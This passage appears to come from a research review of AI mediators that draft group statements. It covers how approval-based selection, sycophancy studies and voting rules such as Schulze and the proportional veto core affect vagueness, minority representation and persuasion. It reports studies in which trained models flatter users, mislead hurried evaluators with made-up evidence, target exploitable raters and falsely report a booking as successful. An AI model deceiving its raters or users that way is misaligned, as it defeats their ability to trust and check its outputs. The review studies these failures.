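These audits show that a model can leave people out because of their rare views, their language or party, or when they spoke. A fair test of the effect of selecting for approval has to subtract these other effects. Suppose a mediator's chosen statements represent minorities 0.05 less well than majorities. If drafts picked at random from the same generator have a gap of 0.04, selecting for approval accounts for only 0.01. Selection could even narrow the gap, since a reward model that correctly predicts a minority's objections will steer the choice away from drafts that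 ignore them.

*Habermolt* includes a rough comparison of this kind for vagueness. Habermolt is a public website where an AI agent interviews a person, writes opinions for her, and ranks group statements on her behalf. Agents also write the statements, and the Schulze method chooses a winner from their rankings. For ten deliberations, the researchers compared the winners with statements produced in nine other ways. Two language models judged whether each statement suited an agent's opinion better than a baseline did, and rated how easily a policymaker could act on it, from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

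Both judges found the winning statements the most representative, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 for being actionable. A statement that a model wrote in one step, with instructions to be specific, got 3.9 and 2.9. The paper concludes that there is a trade-off between being representative and being actionable, much as critics of selecting for approval would expect.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The baseline was a statement that a model wrote in one step when asked for a position most people would endorse. It scored 1.8 and 1.4, so the statements that won the vote were, if anything, slightly more specific than one that nobody had voted on. The judges' ratings also differed sharply on how much representation a statement loses by being specific. One judge rated the specific statement above the baseline for only 26 percent of agents. The other did so for 87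 percent, not far below the 93 percent it gave the winning statements. By the second judge's ratings, a much more specific text would have lost very little representation. No human took part in the judging, and ten deliberations are too few to settle which judge was right.

### Checks by the people represented

Enríquez and colleagues call for ways to let participants flag misrepresentation. The Habermas Machine's critique round is one such way, and Habermolt is an example of a system where checking is optional.

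The site's users can rewrite or withdraw anything their agent has said. Every week the site emails them the recent contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them, so they can review it. But only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one.

There are signs that the agents did not represent most people accurately, although they may have. Opinions that agents wrote on their own initiative were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agent-initiated opinions began with "Technical safety governance is", and it seems unlikely that so many people would have chosen that opening themselves. The comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who complete an interview may already have more distinctive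 views. Even so, it would be a mistake to treat the lack of corrections as approval.

Corrections also do less than a user might expect. Editing an opinion usually updates the agent's notes about the user, which affects what it writes in future but not what it has already said in other deliberations. She would have to find and fix each of those contributions herself, which takes more work the more active her agent has been.

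A more basic problem is that a correction doesn't show why someone made it. Suppose Eve reads the winning statement and then edits the opinion her agent wrote. The agent may have misreported her opinion, in which case the record is now more accurate. Or the agent may have been right, and the statement changed her mind. The edit looks the same either way, so persuasion could be mistaken for improved accuracy. The researchers suggest asking users which it was. That should help, as long as people notice when their views have changed.

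Complaints may also be a poor guide to whose views a summary has left out. In the summary benchmark, the people who described themselves as a minority and the people whose opinions were unusual overlapped by less than 10 percent. Many in the first group were unsure of their opinion and had said much the same as others. One person in the second group thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race, and didn't consider this view unusual. Summaries represented both groups less well, but people who don't know that their view is rare have less reason to suspect that a model has dropped it.

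The form of a text also affects how easily participants can tell whether it represents them. A member of the European Parliament can search a summary for her own name and see at once whether she is missing. A group statement that begins "we believe" has no names, so a participant has to decide whether some general phrase was meant to cover her, which is harder when the wording is vague.

Even attentive participants can miss a problem of emphasis. In the charity experiment, people read the facilitator's restatements as it made them and could object immediately in the chat. Cal would have had no reason to object, because he had suggested 10 percent, and Ann and Ben would also have found their numbers reported correctly. If repetition did shift the allocations, it did so through accurate sentences, and researchers saw the shift only when they compared hundreds of discussions with and without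 a facilitator.

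## What happens when chat assistants are trained on user approval

Most evidence on what happens when developers select for approval comes from chat assistants. An assistant usually writes for one person, who often also rates the reply, while a mediator writes one text for several people who disagree. Writing for people who disagree probably prevents much of the flattery seen in assistants, but it does less to prevent persuasion or false claims that nobody in the group can check.

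### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its model for ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its assistants by reinforcement learning on several scores at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes its changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favor agreeable replies. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how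 the model used its memory of a user, and doesn't say in its account how much weight the ratings had. The episode is good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much.

OpenAI missed the problem partly because none of its pre-release checks measured sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. A developer who compares two versions of a mediator by endorsement alone could make the same mistake, because flattery or persuasion in the new version would raise its score.

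OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with flattery that users come to find annoying, but less with mistaken beliefs that they never discover.

### Do people reward agreement?

Researchers had suspected for years that human ratings encourage sycophancy. To find out why, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness. They had GPT-4 label each pair for 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred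 by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

Sharma and colleagues then selected replies almost exactly as a mediator does, generating up to 32 for each prompt and keeping the one that scored highest on the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant. Choosing from more replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's guess, and repeating the user's mistakes. The chosen replies were less sycophantic still when the researchers prompted the same reward model to value truthfulness.

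The results were worse under reinforcement learning. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against the reward model, the assistant repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their work depended more on whether they said they liked it. The two experiments started from different models, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The other experiment, which gave the more reassuring result, is closer to how a mediator works.

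The reward model was less reliable when the sycophantic replies were well written. For each of 266 common misconceptions, the researchers picked the most convincing sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored this reply higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic reply 45 percent of the time. A mediator choosing from sixteen drafts will rarely have such a convincing false reply among them.

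Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, help to explain why selection can either increase or reduce sycophancy. They prove that when a system keeps the best of *N* drafts, the frequency of any behavior changes by

*N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)).

Here *g* is 1 for a draft that shows the behavior and 0 for one that doesn't, and *U* is the share of drafts that score no higher than the draft in question. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. The formula applies directly to the 2022 DeepMind mediator if the score is the group's average predicted agreement.

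When re-ranking picks the highest-scoring of sixteen drafts, drafts at the 90th percentile are about 3.3 times as common among winners as among drafts in general, while those at the 80th are about 0.6 times as common. The break-even point is around the 83rd percentile, so the number of flattering drafts in the top sixth matters much more than their average score. Re-ranking will make compliments more common if they appear mainly in statements that are already excellent, but it will still discard a mediocre statement that compliments make slightly more popular.

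Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with several public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

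Truthful replies therefore earned more approval on most of these questions, though about a third is a lot of exceptions. The researchers deliberately produced equal numbers of both kinds of reply, so the figure shows only how the reward models score them, not how often an ordinary assistant would agree with a mistake.

### How much sycophancy comes before preference training?

Recent work suggests that researchers may have blamed human preferences for too much. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models at each stage of their training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favor the better of two replies. These are the average scores of the three models, where higher means more sycophantic:

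| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% |
| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Validating the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% |

On the tests of opinions and advice, most of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

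However, the example answers came partly from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training, so the small models may have learned sycophancy from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They also found, using a measure based on the models' internal activity, that the preferred replies in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three model families. Human preferences may therefore still push models towards sycophancy, but these models were already sycophantic.

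In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. They found that base models rarely drop a stated answer when the user objects, while every version with further training does. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found high rates in base models. One possible reason for the difference is that base models often give unstable or muddled answers, so a changed answer need not be a concession to the user. Both results are compatible with supervised fine-tuning teaching much of the behavior.

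This matters for mediators because their generators also go through supervised fine-tuning. The DeepMind teams trained theirs on statements that people had rated highly for quality, and any compliments or confident phrasing in those statements would have carried over into the drafts before any vote. A mediator built on a modern chat assistant may also inherit its sycophancy. In either case, removing the selection step would not fix the problem.

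#### How current models score

Sycophancy has decreased in some models, but it hasn't gone away. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in conversations of five user messages and five replies. A simulated user pressed for agreement, praise or help with something that the facts didn't justify. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2 percent of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4 percent. About a third of the failures were severe. These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the researchers built two versions of each scenario and, if another model had failed one, kept that version.

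Other tests rank the models differently. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), 17 models changed their stance between 5.3 and 55.7 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, while a later relative of it did worst in the other study. The two results don't contradict each other, because both the tests and the model versions differ, but they show that a low score on one test doesn't guarantee good behavior on another.

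The same paper reports that more capable models are less sycophantic. It measures capability by rank on the LMArena leaderboard, which is based on the votes of people who compare models' replies. So among the 12 ranked models, the ones people preferred were less likely to give way. This is some evidence against the view that winning approval requires sycophancy, though large models may be both more popular and better at holding a position for other reasons.

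Instructions strongly affect how sycophantic a model is. When Pulipaka and colleagues told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent. But it became cold, and its failures to respond properly to feelings users had shared rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent of the relevant scenarios. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy to 24.9 percent without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Anthropic describes a milder trade-off in Claude Sonnet 5, which is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more often discouraging or dismissive.

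Coldness is probably less of a problem in a mediator than in a personal assistant, because people don't expect a statement about speed limits to comfort them. Instructing the generator to leave out praise and unsupported claims should therefore have little downside. The instruction would also take effect while the generator is writing the drafts, before the selection step.

These tests all rely on someone's definition of sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, point out that research on the subject doesn't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. To check this for a mediator, researchers would have to ask several people about the same sentence, who might well disagree.

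### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Flattery is fairly easy to recognize, but training may also teach a model to hide its mistakes from the people who rate it, which would be more serious. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on programming problems and questions about long passages, where they could check the answers independently.

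The researchers trained small models by reinforcement learning on scores meant to imitate human judgment. For answers about passages, they used one reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar answers and another on general chat preferences. For programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, or ten minutes to judge a program.

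| What the training rewarded | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted, before | Wrong answers that people accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The trained models got better at defending wrong answers, making up more convincing evidence and contradicting themselves less often. Their wrong programs were harder to read but tended to pass the tests that people wrote for them. The people judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't being lazy.

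Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded answers for actually being correct. The answers improved, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. So the deception came from rewarding answers that looked correct to people in a hurry, not from reinforcement learning itself.

A mediator's developer should worry about this more when participants can't check what a statement claims. Ann knows her own opinion of speed limits, so a statement is unlikely to deceive her about it. But if she hasn't read what the other four wrote, she is much like the people judging answers about a long passage. "Most of us were persuaded by the evidence on road deaths" may sound right to her and be false. She may also be unable to judge the evidence itself, especially if the organizers have asked her not to look anything up.

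The result transfers better to some systems than to others, because the models were small, are now old, and were trained with reinforcement learning rather than having their outputs re-ranked. They are closer to X's AI note writer, although its raters can check outside sources.

### Learning which users to manipulate

A system that can recognize its raters could treat them differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. The researchers repeated the training until approval stopped rising.

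In one experiment, the assistant acted as a counselor to simulated users who described something harmful they wanted to do. Most of the users rewarded good advice, but a small group rewarded encouragement. Even when that group was only 2 percent of users, the assistant learned to recognize its members from clues in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

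Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. An average endorsement rating could hide the same problem in a mediator, since the people affected would rate it highly and the others would have no reason to complain.

Attempts to prevent the behavior had mixed success. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but it had a side effect in an experiment where the assistant had to book tickets and the booking tool failed. The assistant trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it stopped lying about that but learned to talk people out of the trip.

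No real people took part, and the researchers chose how the susceptible users would respond, so the experiments can't establish how common such people are or whether they would really reward bad advice. They do show that a model can learn during training to find a small group of exploitable raters without being told to look for them.

Williams and colleagues add that a model with no information about its rater can only use tactics that work on average. A mediator has some information about its raters because it reads everyone's written opinion before drafting. But it can't send the susceptible person a separate text, which is how the simulated counselor hid its behavior.

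### Choosing the most persuasive reply

The experiment most like a mediator's selection step scored replies for persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with a language model instructed to win them over to a particular side. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

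In some conditions, the model generated at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last study). A reward model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations then chose the reply it predicted would change the person's mind the most.

With open models, selection by the reward model increased the change in opinion by an average of 2.32 points. A small Llama model went from moving people about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Selection also reduced the share of factual claims that were accurate by 2.22 percentage points. Both effects were modest, and the reward model was not designed to favor inaccurate claims.

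The gain was much smaller with commercial models, at 0.63 points on average, and one of the two studies found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The same may be true of mediators. If a modern generator writes sixteen similar statements, re-ranking can't make the selected statement much more persuasive or much more representative.

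Persuasion depended heavily on information. Conversations with more checkable factual claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, and telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or moral appeals. Inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

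This suggests that a mediator can't easily be both vague and persuasive. A statement that every road should have a suitable speed limit, for example, contains no facts that could change anyone's mind. If selection favored persuasion, the winning statements would probably add factual claims and arguments that no participant had offered, and some of these additions would be wrong. Developers can therefore look for claims in the group statement that appear in nobody's opinion.

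Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single 200-word message, but these figures imply that the messages still moved people by about 7 points, so text can persuade without a conversation. This may not apply equally to mediators, because the messages argued for one side, while a mediator starts from opinions on several sides and isn't instructed to change them.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average, even when the reward model had details of the participant's views and background. Knowing each participant's opinion may therefore make a mediator little more persuasive. This makes the precise targeting in the simulations less worrying for political persuasion, although the simulations tested indulging people who already wanted something rather than changing their minds.

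*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that AI is more persuasive than human experts in written conversation. The human mediators in the DeepMind comparison were amateurs, so the AI's narrow win over them may be weak evidence of how persuasive a current model could be if a developer rewarded persuasion.

### From one reader to several

The most alarming results come from training the model itself on approval. When researchers only chose among finished replies, the effects were mixed or just a few percentage points. These selection results are the right comparison for most current mediators, and they suggest that any harm from selection would be moderate. The remaining difference from chat assistants is that a mediator's readers disagree with one another.

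How well opposed readers protect each other from flattery depends on how the group divides, and the protection is weakest for a lone dissenter, who needs it most. Suppose a sentence praising Ann's case for lower speed limits raises the rating of everyone on her side by one point and lowers everyone else's by one. If a group of five splits three to two in her favor, the average rating rises by 0.2 points. If only Dee disagrees with her, it rises by 0.6.

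How a mediator combines opinions also matters. If the sentence lowers Dee's rating by five points and raises the other four people's ratings by only one point each, the average falls by 0.2 and the mediator should reject the sentence. If the mediator uses rankings, as the Habermas Machine does, the version with the sentence wins because four of the five people prefer it, however much Dee dislikes it. The 2022 system, which averaged its scores, also raised the ratings of the least satisfied members, so its reward model probably detected objections.

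Another reason for optimism is that agreeing with people is a large part of a mediator's job. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes assistants more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since she will favor replies that share her misconceptions. Participants in mediation always do both, because they write opinions and then rate a text based on them. But while it is a mistake to reward an assistant for agreeing with Ann when she asks a factual question, a mediator that includes her wish for lower limits in its statement is representing her.

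But the same researchers note that raters on both sides of an issue can reward agreement with their own views. A reward model may then learn that agreement is good, whatever the user believes. In a group with opposed views, such a model would favor a text in which each person can find her own opinion. That text could be either a fair account of the disagreement or a vague statement.

The protection disappears when everyone shares the same mistake. Suppose all five participants wrongly believe that accidents on their road have increased. A statement that begins "Because accidents have increased, we want a lower limit" will please all of them, and correcting the mistake may please nobody, just as with a single user who holds a false belief. The mediator could faithfully write that the participants *believe* accidents have increased, but a council that reads the first version may assume the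 group has checked this.

A group's shared prejudices are a similar problem, particularly prejudices about people who aren't present. If a group of homeowners discusses noisy tenants, no tenant will be there to mark down an unfair sentence. The published experiments offer little evidence on this, because the DeepMind team removed questions that seemed likely to attract discriminatory answers. A more varied group would help only if it included the people being discussed.

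Compliments to the whole group also avoid the check. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models gave disproportionate praise or blame in 16 percent of the sycophancy scenarios, so they probably already have a tendency to flatter that selection could strengthen. It is less clear whether selection would do so. Participants might enjoy reading that they have listened thoughtfully, or they might find such praise irritating from a machine after five minutes of typing.

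Critique rounds add a different kind of pressure because they let participants insist on changes, which they can't do when a mediator writes only once. In the same tests, the most common failure was giving up a well-supported position because the user insisted, and 94 percent of the failures the judge cited came after the first reply. The Habermas Machine gave minority views more weight after its critique round, possibly in part because the model gives way to whoever complains. Opposed critics should balance each other to some extent, but if four people are content and one writes an angry objection, the pressure comes from only one direction.

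Opposed readers offer no protection in a private exchange. If an AI coach talks to Ann alone before the group stage and its developer trains it on her ratings, it is a chat assistant, and the evidence about chat assistants applies almost unchanged. The same is true of an agent that interviews her and writes her opinion, like the ones on Habermolt.

A coach's influence would also carry over into the group statement. Suppose the coach praises Ann's first thoughts until she is certain that every town needs a 20 mph limit, and she then writes this as her opinion. A faithful mediator will represent that opinion, and a researcher who compares the statement with what she wrote will find nothing wrong. To detect the coach's effect, the researcher would need a record of what Ann thought before the conversation.

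## Fairness rules and minority weighting, tested by proof and simulation

The aggregation rule partly determines how well readers with opposing views protect one another, and a developer can change it without retraining anything. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, offers many rules that treat minorities better than a simple average does.

None of these rules can help with a mistake everyone shares or a compliment everyone enjoys, because any rule that respects unanimous preferences will favor wording everybody likes. Changing the rule only matters when participants disagree about the wording.

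### Caring more about the least satisfied

The 2022 DeepMind system could combine the predicted ratings *u*₁ to *u*ₙ of *n* people with any member of this family of welfare functions:

W = [(1/*n*) Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)).

α controls how much extra weight low ratings get. At α = 0, W is the ordinary mean of the ratings. As α approaches 1, W becomes the geometric mean, which ranks statements by the product of their ratings. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

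In the earlier invented example, five people rated a majority statement 7, 7, 7, 1 and 1, a specific compromise 6, 6, 6, 3 and 3, and a vague statement 5 each. The rules judge the three statements as follows:

| Rule | Majority statement | Specific compromise | Vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (α = 0) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Product of ratings (same order as α = 1) | 343 | 1,944 | 3,125 |
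| Lowest rating (α → ∞) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Head-to-head wins | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every rule in the family chooses the vague statement. Head-to-head voting ranks the three statements in the opposite order, because Ann, Ben and Cal outvote Dee and Eve by 3 to 2 in every comparison. The Schulze method therefore picks the statement that Dee and Eve strongly reject. None of these rules picks the specific compromise.

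Giving more weight to the least satisfied people can even cause a vague statement to win. In the earlier variant where Dee and Eve give the vague statement a 4, the compromise wins on the mean, but the vague statement still wins on the product (2,000 to 1,944) and on the lowest rating (4 to 3). A developer who switched from the mean to either of those rules for the sake of fairness would get a vaguer statement in this case.

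This happens because Dee and Eve would rather have an empty statement than a compromise they partly dislike. If the empty statement annoyed them and they rated it 2, the compromise would win under all three rules. The effect of raising α therefore depends on how dissenters feel about vague text, which nobody seems to have measured. Raising α may also matter less in practice than in this example, since the lowest-rating rule showed no benefit for the least satisfied member in the 2022 experiments.

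### Giving the minority extra weight

A more direct remedy is to count the minority's ratings more heavily. Let *s* be Dee and Eve's combined share of the total weight. The weighted averages are 7 − 6*s* for the majority statement, 6 − 3*s* for the compromise and 5 for the vague statement. The majority statement wins if *s* is below 1/3, and the vague statement wins if *s* is above it. All three tie at exactly 1/3, so no weight makes the compromise win outright.

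The remedy looks better if Dee and Eve give the vague statement a 4. The compromise then wins whenever *s* is between 1/3 and 1/2, which includes their ordinary share of 0.4. Some protection for the minority helps here, but more isn't always better, because counting their ratings double would raise *s* to 0.57 and the vague statement would win again.

Weighting is also limited to choosing among existing drafts. A critique round, which also raised the minority's weight, can change the drafts, so it seems a more promising way to use a minority's influence.

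A developer also has to decide who the minority is. The DeepMind team used people's answers to the original question, but the same person can be in the minority on speed limits for main roads and in the majority on limits near schools. Giving extra weight to everyone who opposes lower limits would amplify the opponents' most common reasons and do little for the one person with an unusual reason.

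#### Hold-outs and exaggeration

Rules that protect the least satisfied person give a lot of power to anyone who is hard to satisfy. Suppose Eve rates every statement 1, except "Road safety matters to everyone", which she rates 2. If only the lowest rating counts, that statement wins as long as nobody else rates it below 2. Under the mean, her preference for it adds only a fifth of a point to its score. A mediator can't tell from the ratings whether Eve is defending something vital to her or just being stubborn, so a rule strong enough to protect her vital interests will also give her the same power when she is being stubborn.

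People can also pretend to be hard to satisfy, whether or not they are in a minority. In the original example, the vague statement is about to win, but Ann rates it 5 and the compromise 6. If she claims to rate the vague statement 2, its mean falls to 4.4, its product to 1,250 and its lowest rating to 2. The compromise, which she prefers, then wins under all three rules.

Dee could respond by rating the compromise 1 instead of 3. Under the mean, this backfires because the majority statement, which Dee likes least, wins with 4.6, while the compromise and the vague statement both score 4.4.

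The Habermas Machine uses rankings, so people can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer an option, but they can still rank strategically. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more options, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, unless one person decides every outcome.

If a mediator predicts ratings, participants who exaggerate would do so in their written opinion or critique (for example, "I could never accept a limit below 30"), and repeat users would have the most reason to try it.

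### Veto rights in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it readily overrides a minority to satisfy a slight majority. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects the insult.

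Their alternative is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of participants a right to block statements, and the right grows with the size of the group. A group *T* out of *n* people blocks a statement *a* if there is a set *S* of statements that all of its members prefer to *a*, and

share of drafts in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n* + ε.

The share is how often the generator would write a statement in *S*. A larger slack ε makes blocking harder, and at ε = 0 the groups have their full blocking rights. A statement is in the core if no group blocks it.

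Under this rule, with five people and sixteen equally likely drafts, each person can block the three drafts she ranks lowest. That removes at most fifteen drafts, and Moulin's theory guarantees that at least one remains even after larger groups have used their blocking rights. In the example with the insult, any group larger than 1 percent of the participants could block it if they all ranked it last.

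The veto core also picks the compromise in the three-statement example, which no rule in the welfare family could do. If the three drafts are equally likely, Dee and Eve block the majority statement because they prefer two thirds of the drafts to it and, as 40 percent of the group, need more than 60 percent. Ann, Ben and Cal block the vague statement because they also prefer two thirds of the drafts to it and, as 60 percent of the group, need only 40 percent. Nobody can block the compromise.

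But this result depends on the generator's mix of drafts. If 70 percent were vague, with the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, there would be enough vague drafts for Dee and Eve to block the compromise. Ann, Ben and Cal could no longer block the vague statement, which would be the only one left. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of drafts has to be broadly acceptable to the participants. Veto rights are fair relative to what the generator tends to write, so they can't correct a generator that tends to write vague statements.

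#### What the proofs and simulations add

To find a statement in the core, Chooi and colleagues collect a set of drafts, then repeatedly pick a voter at random to delete their least favorite until one draft is left. They prove that the number of drafts needed depends on ε and on how certain the result must be, but not on the size of the population.

With a slack of 0.1, sixteen drafts have at least an 81 percent chance of including a statement in the core. Identifying one takes many more drafts, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the slack. For a slack of 0.1 and 95 percent certainty, the paper's worst-case formula requires nearly 11,000 drafts, though far fewer were enough in its simulations.

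For those simulations, a language model played 100 American adults with varied backgrounds, wrote a statement for each of them and ranked all 100 statements on each one's behalf. Each voting rule saw only 20 voters and 20 statements. The researchers then calculated how much slack the winning statement would need to be in the core for the full population, where less is better. On abortion, the topic with the largest differences between most of the rules, the averages were:

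| How the statement was chosen | Slack needed |
|---|---|
| A veto-based rule | 0.001 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.008 |
| Schulze method | 0.011 |
| Random choice | 0.061 |
| Most first-place votes | 0.087 |

The veto-based rule was designed to satisfy this measure, so its win is unsurprising. It is more informative that the Schulze method lost by so little. A slack of 0.011 means that ignoring about one voter in a hundred would stop every veto, and on the other five topics the slack was 0.004 or lower. The Schulze method can override a minority in principle, but it rarely came close to doing so in these simulations. No humans took part, and a language model playing 100 people may produce milder conflicts than 100 real people would.

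The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement, which worked well for the general population. But when all the simulated voters were conservatives, the model's statements on abortion needed a slack of 0.20 even when it was given 20 of the voters' rankings. That is slightly worse than choosing one of the voters' statements at random. Descriptions of the voters reduced the slack to 0.11. The veto-based rule, which chose among statements written from the voters' own perspectives, stayed at about 0.001. When a group's views are far from the model's defaults, the source of the drafts can matter far more than which sensible voting rule is used.

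### Building fairness into the writing

One response is to apply the fairness rule while the model writes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) treats a statement as a series of choices, each adding a token (a word or part of a word). The paper represents each participant with a language model given that person's opinion, and uses the probability this model assigns to a text as a proxy for how much the person likes it.

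Their strongest guarantee applies to a lottery over statements. Suppose a lottery *p* gives person *i* an expected utility of *U*ᵢ(*p*). It is in the "ex-ante core" if there is no group *S* and no other lottery *p*′ such that

(|*S*|/*n*) × *U*ᵢ(*p*′) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*) for everyone in *S*,

with a strict gain for at least one of them. In other words, two people out of five are entitled to control 40 percent of the probability. If they could do better with a 40 percent chance of a lottery they choose, and nothing the rest of the time, the original lottery has shortchanged them.

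The lottery that maximizes the product of everyone's expected utilities is always in this core, a result Blair and Larson take from earlier work. Let *p* be the lottery with the highest product. Moving a little probability from *p* to any other lottery *p*′ can't raise the product, so the ratios *U*ᵢ(*p*′)/*U*ᵢ(*p*) add up to at most *n*. If a group *S* had a valid complaint, each member would have a ratio of at least *n*/|*S*|, and at least one would have a higher ratio. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than *n*, which is impossible.

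The guarantee does protect minorities, but it doesn't rule out vague statements. If we use the ratings from the three-statement example as utilities, always choosing the majority statement is outside the core, because Dee and Eve get 1 from it and could get 40 percent of 5, which is 2. Always choosing the compromise is in the core, and so is always choosing the vague statement, which has the highest product of utilities of any lottery over the three.

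Blair and Larson's measure of utility may add a bias towards short statements. They multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a statement, so an extra token can never raise the result.

The method is also hard to apply to long texts because it needs a list of all possible statements. Even with only three options per token, a 50-token statement has more than 10²³ versions. Blair and Larson checked the guarantee on a toy problem with 81 possible texts. For longer texts, they suggest choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, but the result is then fair only relative to the statements that remain. They prove that this shortcut can be arbitrarily bad, because it may discard the one statement that everybody likes. Even a fair lottery can produce a statement that some participants hate, because it is fair only before the draw.

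#### Searching for a single statement

When a group needs one statement, Blair and Larson search for the text that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. They point out that a greedy search, which takes the best next token every time, may choose noncommittal words if every informative word would displease someone. A search that looks further ahead can find a controversial claim followed by a qualification that makes it acceptable. This plausibly explains how concern for the least satisfied member produces vague text, though they didn't test it directly.

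They tried two ways to look further ahead. Finite lookahead considers every short continuation before choosing a token, and beam search extends several promising partial statements at once. They judged the results by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Each statement's score was its highest perplexity under any participant's model, so lower is better.

| Method | Llama writes and scores | Gemma writes, Llama scores |
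|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 10.16 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.49 |
| Best of several drafts | 6.35 | 7.67 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 | 12.48 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | not tested |

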